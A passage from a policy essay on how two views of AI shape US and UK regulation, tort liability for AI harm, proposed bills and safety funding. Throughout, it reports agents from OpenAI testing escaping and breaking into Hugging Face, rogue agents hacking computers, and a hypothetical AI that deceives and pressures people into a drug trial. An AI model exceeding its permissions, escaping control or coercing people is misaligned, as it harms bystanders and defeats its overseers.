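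The case for these transparency laws doesn't depend on either description of AI. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents are normal duties in many industries, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency too. In a November 2025 letter opposing federal preemption, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) defended SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" that protects the public without slowing innovation, an argument that requires no view on superintelligence. But the discontinuity camp has shaped whom the laws cover, through the compute threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk, and without people worried about catastrophe the laws might never have existed. SB 1047 and SB 53 came from the same campaign, and a legislator thinking only about AI in hiring or medicine would have had little reason to choose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

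SB 53 has broad appeal, but it requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and follow them, so a company can comply even if its plan is weak.

### The fight over who may regulate

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides (or "preempts") state AI laws, although the Trump administration and some members of Congress have been trying to override them since 2025. That year, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating uses as well as models, so it did not fit the kind of regulation that follows from either description.

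President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal rules already displace parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law.

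In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower approach to Congress in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, but left them free to regulate the use of AI. In an opinion piece for Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". This division of labour suits both descriptions fairly well, because a dangerous model can hurt people in any state, while Utah can decide for itself how AI should be used in therapy for its residents.

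However, the line between development and use is hard to draw. A state law requiring chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users regulates a use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption.

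The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar only new state duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. That would still displace much of SB 53 and RAISE. On 19 November Trahan proposed a further change, "floor preemption", which would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones. This should appeal to both camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators over one, and someone who fears a catastrophe would not want a weak federal law to override a stronger one in California.

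None of this is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. Athena Smith and her co-authors think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

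### Whether sector rules have followed

People who say governments should regulate AI's uses rather than its development ought to support good rules on uses. Matsui's letter cites existing examples, including a New York City law on automated hiring tools, a Tennessee law against imitating people's voices and likenesses, and a Utah law that legislators extended to mental health chatbots. Connecticut now requires employers that announce mass layoffs to say whether AI was a reason. These laws address specific problems, as Ramzanali and Pascal recommend, but New York City's is older than "AI as Normal Technology" and the others can be justified without the essay.

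The most ambitious use-based rules in the United States and Europe have lost ground, while the main rules on frontier models have survived. In 2024 Colorado passed the leading American example, a law meant to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Europe has also delayed its high-risk rules.

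The Trump administration's conduct is particularly hard to reconcile with a sincere preference for regulating uses of AI. In September it persuaded the G20 to endorse separate rules for each sector, but at home it had sued to stop a state from regulating AI in hiring and housing. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium also supported blocking laws on how AI is used for ten years. In these cases the argument for sector rules, when people made it at all, served mainly to oppose other rules.

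But opponents have relied more on the argument that safety rules would make their country lose the race for AI, usually to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) traces how governments and companies came to make this claim. He replies that a lead in AI doesn't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The race argument, like Sacks's warning about China, depends little on the idea that AI is ordinary.

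Describing AI as ordinary technology has itself led to few sector rules, but it isn't the main reason governments have rejected or postponed such rules. If a witness opposes a compute threshold on the grounds that governments should regulate uses of AI instead, legislators can test that position by asking which rule on uses the witness would support this year and who would pay to enforce it.

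## How each description shapes liability for harm

No federal statute requires American developers to make their AI models safe, so much of the pressure to do so has to come from the threat of lawsuits. The Trump administration prefers this arrangement. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But whether creators are liable depends on which part of tort law a court applies, and that depends partly on whether the judge thinks AI is more like a car or dynamite.

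### Negligence, defective products and pet tigers

Negligence is the usual basis for a claim. A victim has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses a car accident to explain the limits of negligence. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have stayed at home. Similarly, a court would examine how a developer tested its model, but probably not whether the developer should have built it. The victim must also identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury, though most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

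A developer can't escape a negligence claim just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios for weather warnings. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible. This precedent could help someone who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If known methods of control would have stopped the agents, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, OpenAI was probably negligent, even if other companies skipped the same precautions. But if nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably, a developer could take every reasonable precaution, still cause the same damage, and owe nothing. Negligence law therefore works best when AI is the kind of technology Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

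Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if the victim never bought anything from the manufacturer. A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, has an unsafe design or lacks proper warnings. Victims of an unsafe design usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which makes these cases much like negligence cases. Product liability traditionally covers goods but not services or ideas, so a great deal depends on whether a chatbot is a product.

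Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, doesn't require carelessness or a defect. The owner of a pet tiger that bites someone is liable on much the same basis, however careful they were. Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

### Whether training a model is like blasting

American judges often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Under its test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

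How a judge describes AI affects both conditions for strict liability. If AI is an ordinary technology, it is in wide use and people can manage its dangers, so strict liability would not apply. If AI is a break with earlier technologies, a few companies are doing something whose dangers nobody can remove, and strict liability might apply. People who call AI an ordinary technology most like to compare it to electricity. The Restatement's commentary treats electric wires as being in common usage because they reach nearly every home, even though a single company may run them all.

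Deploying a chatbot almost certainly fails the test. In a 2025 Rutgers University survey, 57% of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT at least once (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Chatbots can contribute to serious injuries, including suicides, but most conversations are harmless and developers can reduce the risk by changing the design. A judge would probably decide that chatbots are too common and too easy to improve to resemble dynamite.

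Training a frontier model has a better chance of counting as abnormally dangerous because only a handful of companies do it, so on a narrow reading it is not in common usage. A company could reply that its models, like electric wires, reach most homes. But courts treat blasting as abnormally dangerous even though it benefits everyone who uses the roads and tunnels it makes possible.

The risk would be harder to prove. A plaintiff could cite a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The company's lawyers could answer with "AI as Normal Technology", which classes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk that may be zero. A judge who accepted that argument would probably find no "highly significant" risk.

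The test for abnormally dangerous activities also fits some catastrophes better than others, because it requires the danger to remain even when everyone involved is careful. A model that escapes despite its developer's precautions fits this requirement well, but a terrorist using a chatbot to make a pathogen fits it poorly because the terrorist is not taking reasonable care. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not qualify either, because the agents injured nobody and do not seem to have damaged physical property. No American court appears to have held that AI development is abnormally dangerous.

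### Who should pay for misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to rules set in advance, but they worry that victims may be unable to prove causation and that lawsuits may discourage useful development. Proof is difficult when several people have influenced what an AI system did. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the fault could lie with the developer that trained it, the company that set it up or the employee who gave it instructions. American courts have hardly begun to decide such cases. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security says it remains unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). However, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability itself breaks the chain of causation. Courts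 usually require the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into someone's computers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses electricity to argue against making developers pay for misuse. A power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but suing it because a customer misused electricity would make no sense. The paper argues that AI is a similar foundation for other products, and that any liability regime for frontier development would in practice make developers pay no matter how careful they had been.

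Comparing AI to electricity is less favourable to developers than it looks. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face, and no customer was misusing them. The break-in was therefore more like a fire from a fallen power line, for which a power company can be liable, than a crime committed using its electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan's call for companies to be clearly liable for what their agents do is consistent with this comparison. The comparison is also imperfect for misuse, because a power company can't make electricity that won't run a criminal's computer, but a developer can train a model to refuse many criminal requests. Weil makes a related point about guns, whose makers Congress protected in 2005 from most lawsuits over criminal misuse. Nobody can build a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards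 against misuse.

The worry about discouraging development is reasonable, but unclear liability can also discourage adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how small drones spread rapidly in the United States after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. A hospital might similarly be more willing to buy an AI system if it knew that developers would have to pay for their own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose making a model's developer responsible for every setting in which someone might use it, since the developer can't know them all.

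### Weil's case for making developers pay

Weil compares AI risk to pollution. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage from its smoke will produce too much smoke, and a company that doesn't bear the risks of its AI will take too many. Governments can tax carbon because they can measure emissions and estimate the damage from each ton. Nobody can measure how much risk a training run adds, but people can often trace harm from AI to a particular system afterwards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (August 2024), Weil therefore proposed strict liability for AI harm, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and extra damages after near misses.

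His best argument for strict liability is that it encourages developers to invent new precautions. A negligence rule encourages a developer to adopt established safety practices, because a court will look for those, but gives it little reason to look for better ones. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for all the harm it causes, so it gains from any new method that prevents harm. This matters most if current methods are inadequate, as the AI Futures Project believes, and less if ordinary precautions are good enough.

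Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until better regulation exists, and worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. A company whose model helps discover a new drug may earn a small share of the drug's value to patients. If it has to pay for all the harm it does, it will drop some projects worth doing. Weil acknowledges these wider benefits and would reward them with grants, tax credits and prizes, but governments would then have to identify the beneficial projects, which is hard.

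A company that believes in catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily favour strict liability. In 2024 Anthropic objected to parts of California's SB 1047 in a letter to state lawmakers. It preferred to hold companies responsible only for "actual catastrophes", and only if their safety plans fell short of best practices or relevant standards, which is close to an ordinary negligence rule. Weil pointed out that Anthropic, in the same letter, described AI safety as a young field whose best practices were still being researched, so following them might not protect anyone. He added that nobody could sue over human extinction.

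### When the harm is more than a company can pay

Even strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a very large disaster. Suppose a company's AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the company can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. These numbers are invented. In billions of dollars a year, the expected harm to society and the company's expected liability are

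$$0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$$

The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $10 million. Suppose a better containment system would halve the risk and cost the company $50 million a year. It would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year but the company's expected liability by only $5 million, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it.

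Some of the largest AI companies could pay far more than $10 billion, though the disaster itself might wipe out much of their value. Mandatory insurance would raise the amount available. If the company in the example had to insure itself for $100 billion, the expected payout would rise to $100 million a year, and the premium would have to cover it. The containment system would then save the insurer $50 million a year, which equals the system's cost. Weil adds that an insurer might be more cautious than an executive who doubts that AI is dangerous. The insurer would also charge for the risk from the beginning.

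But insurers may not know what to charge because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, AI catastrophe has no record of similar events. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but those harms give insurers little basis for pricing one that has never happened. If no insurer would sell the policy, the requirement would ban every developer without enough money to insure itself. A government that had rejected licensing would then have put insurers in charge of something similar. Even if insurers did sell the policy, $100 billion would cover only a tenth of the harm in the example.

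AI companies could also raise the money by sharing liability, as American nuclear operators do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must carry private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at about that level, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage. If five AI companies, each able to pay $10 billion, agreed to cover one another's disasters this way, $50 billion would be available for the accident in the example. Each company would also have a reason to make sure its rivals were careful.

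Weil objects that a liability cap leaves the public bearing the worst risks, the ones he most wants developers to consider. He thinks a cap was tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. This is a good reason not to set a cap below what the companies could pay. A cap above that amount does less harm, because bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the developer alone responsible. Sharing the burden would still be harder for AI than it was for nuclear power, which can spread it over more than 90 reactors. There are only a few AI companies, and they would have to let competitors inspect their most valuable secrets.

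Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to recruit enough people honestly, tricks and pressures people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 in harm to each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would have the company also pay the victims that $2 billion, or $20 million each, as punitive damages, which courts normally use to punish especially bad conduct.

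This can close the gap completely if near misses are common enough. In the earlier example, suppose the company has 100 near misses for every catastrophe, or one every ten years. An award of $9.9 billion after each would add $990 million a year to its expected liability, bringing the total to $1 billion. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $99 billion, which the company can't pay. Its expected liability would then be at most $110 million a year. Weil accepts this limit, and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

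American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI could seldom prove. In the drug trial, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation for the injuries, but the Supreme Court has indicated that awards much above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Companies could also respond by preventing the small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, and would allow the extra damages only where the best precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one.

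The jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In a trial over a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, Kokotajlo might testify that the risk was large and Narayanan that it was close to zero. The award could differ by billions of dollars depending on whose description of AI the jury believed. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can make it after seeing how a particular system failed. That is true, but a regulator who overestimates the risk can correct the rule later, while a jury that makes the same mistake could destroy a company with one enormous verdict.

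### What European law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software and AI systems as products. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. If technical complexity makes the case too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person has shown that it is likely.

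These rules fit a chatbot that injures its user much better than an agent that escapes during testing. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also deals with products that manufacturers have put on the market or into service, so it may not cover an unreleased model. In many cases a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could defeat claims over some of the unforeseen dangers that most worry the discontinuity camp.

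The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

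### Whether a chatbot is a product in America

Giella notes that American AI companies generally call their chatbots services, platforms or tools. This ordinary-technology language can help a company avoid product liability.

The best-known test is Garcia v. Character.AI, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claim concerned its design but not where it concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, but the decision was narrow and preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had considered the question.

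Other families have brought similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging defective design and negligence. In these cases, it helps the families to show that the company could have built a safer chatbot, which victims of a defective design usually have to prove. They don't need to show that AI is superhuman or uncontrollable. Describing AI as an ordinary product therefore makes it easier to hold companies responsible for this kind of harm.

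### Bills that would change who pays

Legislators and advocates have proposed many ways to settle these questions. The table compares several by how they would affect developers and how their supporters describe AI.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Supporters' description |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal, 2025) | Liable for defective AI systems | A product like toy cars, car brakes and aspirin |
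| RISE Act (federal, 2025) | Protected when licensed professionals use their AI | A professional's tool |
| New Jersey A5607 (2026) | Liable when chatbots injure users, even after taking reasonable care | A consumer product |
| Product liability model bill (for states, 2026) | Liable as manufacturers of frontier models | A product like cars, medicines and power tools |
| ARCH Act model bill (for states, 2026) | Strictly liable for catastrophes | An activity like blasting or storing explosives |
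| AI Agent Accountability Act (federal, 2026) | Liable for recklessly designed agents that hack | A product that can go "rogue" |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley noted that parents can sue the manufacturer if a faulty toy car hurts their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. Some of the bill's provisions are strong despite this mild comparison. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a system as part of its design, so a developer could not easily disown them. A victim would not have to prove that a safer design existed if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this term.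 If a developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the victim could claim from the business that deployed the system. States could keep stronger protections.

The bill's strict liability applies to defects that exist when a company sells or distributes a system. A model that escapes before release might not be covered, although the victim could still try to prove negligence. Treating AI as an ordinary product leaves the same gap here as in Europe.

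Senator Cynthia Lummis used similar language to argue for less liability. Promoting the RISE Act, she complained that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their "tools" responsibly, PYMNTS reported. The bill assumes that a doctor or lawyer can tell when an AI system is wrong. That will become less plausible as the systems surpass these professionals at parts of their work. Some proposals would limit liability only for developers that meet certain conditions. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models.

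New Jersey's bill A5607 is stricter than most product law. Car makers generally pay only when a car is defective, but the bill would require chatbot providers to ensure that using their chatbots injures no user. It covers general-purpose chatbots, and it applies to businesses that make them available as well as to developers. An Assembly committee advanced it by five votes to one on 19 October, and in mid-November it was waiting for another committee to consider it. Because its main duty is to users, it would do little for a bystander whose computer an agent attacks. A second New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine companies $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harms, but would excuse those that had made reasonable efforts.

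The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published two model bills for states in July 2026, one based on each description. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues for treating frontier models like cars and power tools. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. The institute wants developers to pay for harm, and it evidently chooses whichever comparison suits the type of harm. The bills are compatible because the first covers a wider range of injuries and the second covers only disasters.

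The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide whether it is in common usage. The bill would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. But the bill does not require insurance or provide damages for near misses. Its findings say that these harms could be too large for a victim or a business customer to absorb or insure against, and the largest could bankrupt the developer too. The bill would make lawsuits much easier to win after a catastrophe, but it would not ensure that the developer had the money to pay.

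Both of the institute's bills would stop a company from arguing that its AI "acted on its own". This matters because talk of rogue agents can make it seem that no human is to blame. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, but when an agent breaks into a computer without instructions, no person obviously intended the break-in. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

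Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that both can face criminal penalties for hacking. At his hearing on "Rogue AI", Hawley said of the agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product". He described what agents can do in alarming terms but still took an ordinary view of who should pay for the harm. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a company that was merely careless might escape liability under the bill.

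Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October, would go further by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position. The bill could also apply to agents whether or not a judge considers them products or abnormally dangerous.

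## What each description gets funded

The threat of a lawsuit may persuade an AI company to spend more on its own precautions, but a government or a donor has to pay for a school district's security team. The two descriptions of AI lead to different funding priorities. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology will spend mostly on protecting the places where it could do harm, such as hospitals and power grids. Someone who expects a discontinuity will spend mostly on the models, including on interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

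### Where the lists overlap

The table compares the two camps' spending priorities. Hardly anyone in either camp objects to any of this spending, so "lower priority" doesn't mean opposition.

| Spending | Ordinary technology | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Defending hospitals, schools and power grids against cyberattack | Priority | Lower priority |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Priority | Lower priority |
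| Studying how people, including criminals, really use AI | Priority | Lower priority |
| Collecting reports of incidents | Priority | Priority |
| Research on controlling AI agents | Priority | Priority |
| Government experts who can test models for dangerous capabilities | Priority | Priority |
| Alignment research | Lower priority | Priority |
| Interpretability research | Lower priority | Priority |

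Both camps support three of the eight items, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want experts in government because officials who understand AI make better policy, and because testing a model early can give defenders time to prepare. The AI Futures Project wants testing because a model might be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. A finance ministry can hire the experts without settling that disagreement.

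In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy" and ask for more money for the questions their own view makes important. They point to a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, takes its cases from news reports, so it will miss a fraud that a bank kept quiet. They also suggest adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. For example, Kapoor and a member of the AI Futures Project could agree on a test of whether containment holds as agents improve, and write down beforehand which results would change their minds.

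The two camps can compromise more easily on funding than on licensing, but budgets are still finite. They compete for money more than for staff, because the work they want funded requires different skills. Hospitals need technicians who can replace old equipment and install updates, while interpretability research needs machine learning specialists.

### Why the sums don't add up to a total

The next table gives the main public funding figures for 2025 and 2026. The figure for the British institute's regular budget is from DSIT (2025), the country's science department, and the October 2026 figures are from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

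| Date | Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund (UK) | £5m | Grants for preventing misuse and protecting critical systems |
| October 2025 | AI Security Institute (UK) | £60m a year until 2029/30 | The whole institute |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project (led by the UK) | Over £27m | Alignment grants, paid for by governments, companies and foundations |
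| October 2026 | AI Security Institute (UK) | £120m extra | Testing, research and technical standards |
| October 2026 | National AI Biosecurity Initiative (UK) | £165m | A laboratory, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| October 2026 | National Cyber Shield and a vulnerability centre (UK) | £130m | AI tools for cyber defence |
| Fiscal 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Up to $10m | Testing models and developing standards |
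| Fiscal 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | $235m | Enforcing all export controls, not only those on AI chips |
| July 2026 | Genesis Mission (US) | Over $5bn | Using AI to speed up scientific research |

Adding these figures together would be misleading. Some are for one year and others for several, and the Treasury gave no period for the institute's extra £120 million. The same money may also appear twice, because the institute leads the Alignment Project and helps to pay for it. A budget figure can also be a minimum or a maximum rather than an exact amount. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million on its AI centre.

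Some of the help comes as credits instead of money. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the Alignment Project included £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for free use of their AI, more than the government's £165 million. A credit presumably costs the company less than its face value, and is worth little to a laboratory that needs freezers and technicians.

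Public programmes provide only part of the funding, because foundations make grants and AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Companies also run defensive programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants. Kapoor and Narayanan called both important but insufficient in their May 2026 follow-up.

### Britain after the break-in

Before the incidents of 2026, Britain planned to cut its AI Security Institute's budget slightly. DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year for four years, which it described as enough to "maintain current operations". With inflation, that £60 million would have bought less each year. In October 2026, the Treasury added £120 million, half the four-year total.

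Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during testing. The incidents probably helped, given the timing. But the largest security item in the package was for biosecurity, which had little to do with the escaped agents in those incidents. HM Treasury also gave an economic reason in its announcement, saying that Britain would realise AI's opportunities only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

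The package is the best example so far of a government paying for resilience against AI. The cyber and biosecurity items come to £295 million, about two and a half times the institute's extra funding. The £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures would help against natural epidemics as well as engineered ones, which makes it a "no regret" policy. The £60 million National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million fund for British companies with new ideas for defence.

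It's much less clear that the ordinary-technology description raised this money. The AI minister argued that Britain must protect itself "as AI becomes more powerful", which someone who expects superintelligence could also have written. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against relabelling old dangers as AI risks, and the government did that when it put "AI" in the name of its biosecurity initiative. But they also wrote in their 2025 essay that governments had long spent far too little on dangers such as pandemics, and that it would be good if fear of AI made them act. That happened in Britain too, and the relabelling may have helped persuade the Treasury to pay.

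The AI label could still distort what the money buys. Officials with an AI budget will tend to look for AI tools, even where a more conventional measure would work better. The new £70 million vulnerability centre will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but a hospital that receives a long list of weaknesses still needs someone to fix them. The Treasury's list of security measures doesn't include screening DNA orders, one of the cheaper defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

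### Ten million dollars in Washington

The United States has a far smaller public body for testing AI models than Britain does, even though its AI companies are far larger. This body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

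Politicians in both parties agree that this is too little. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, a House committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

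The money hadn't arrived by November. The centre's director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring in more money.

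In the meantime the administration renamed the centre, which tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name uses the discontinuity camp's most dramatic term, but the centre still had $10 million. This small natural experiment in how a description affects a budget isn't over, because Congress sets budgets a year at a time and could still provide more for fiscal 2027. Britain, by contrast, found its extra money within about three months of the break-in.

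American spending on resilience has fared no better. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps hospitals, utilities and government departments defend their computers. In April the president's budget proposed cutting CISA and NIST while spending more on AI and quantum research, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). By late November CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no confirmed director. YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026) reported that hackers had got into CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems within eight days. Those agencies would have needed the same defences whether or not the hackers used AI.

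The White House also left CISA out of public discussions of its new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure without CISA's help. A government that accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's description, including its advice to prepare, would have put CISA near the centre of its AI policy.

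### Why resilience gets less than it needs

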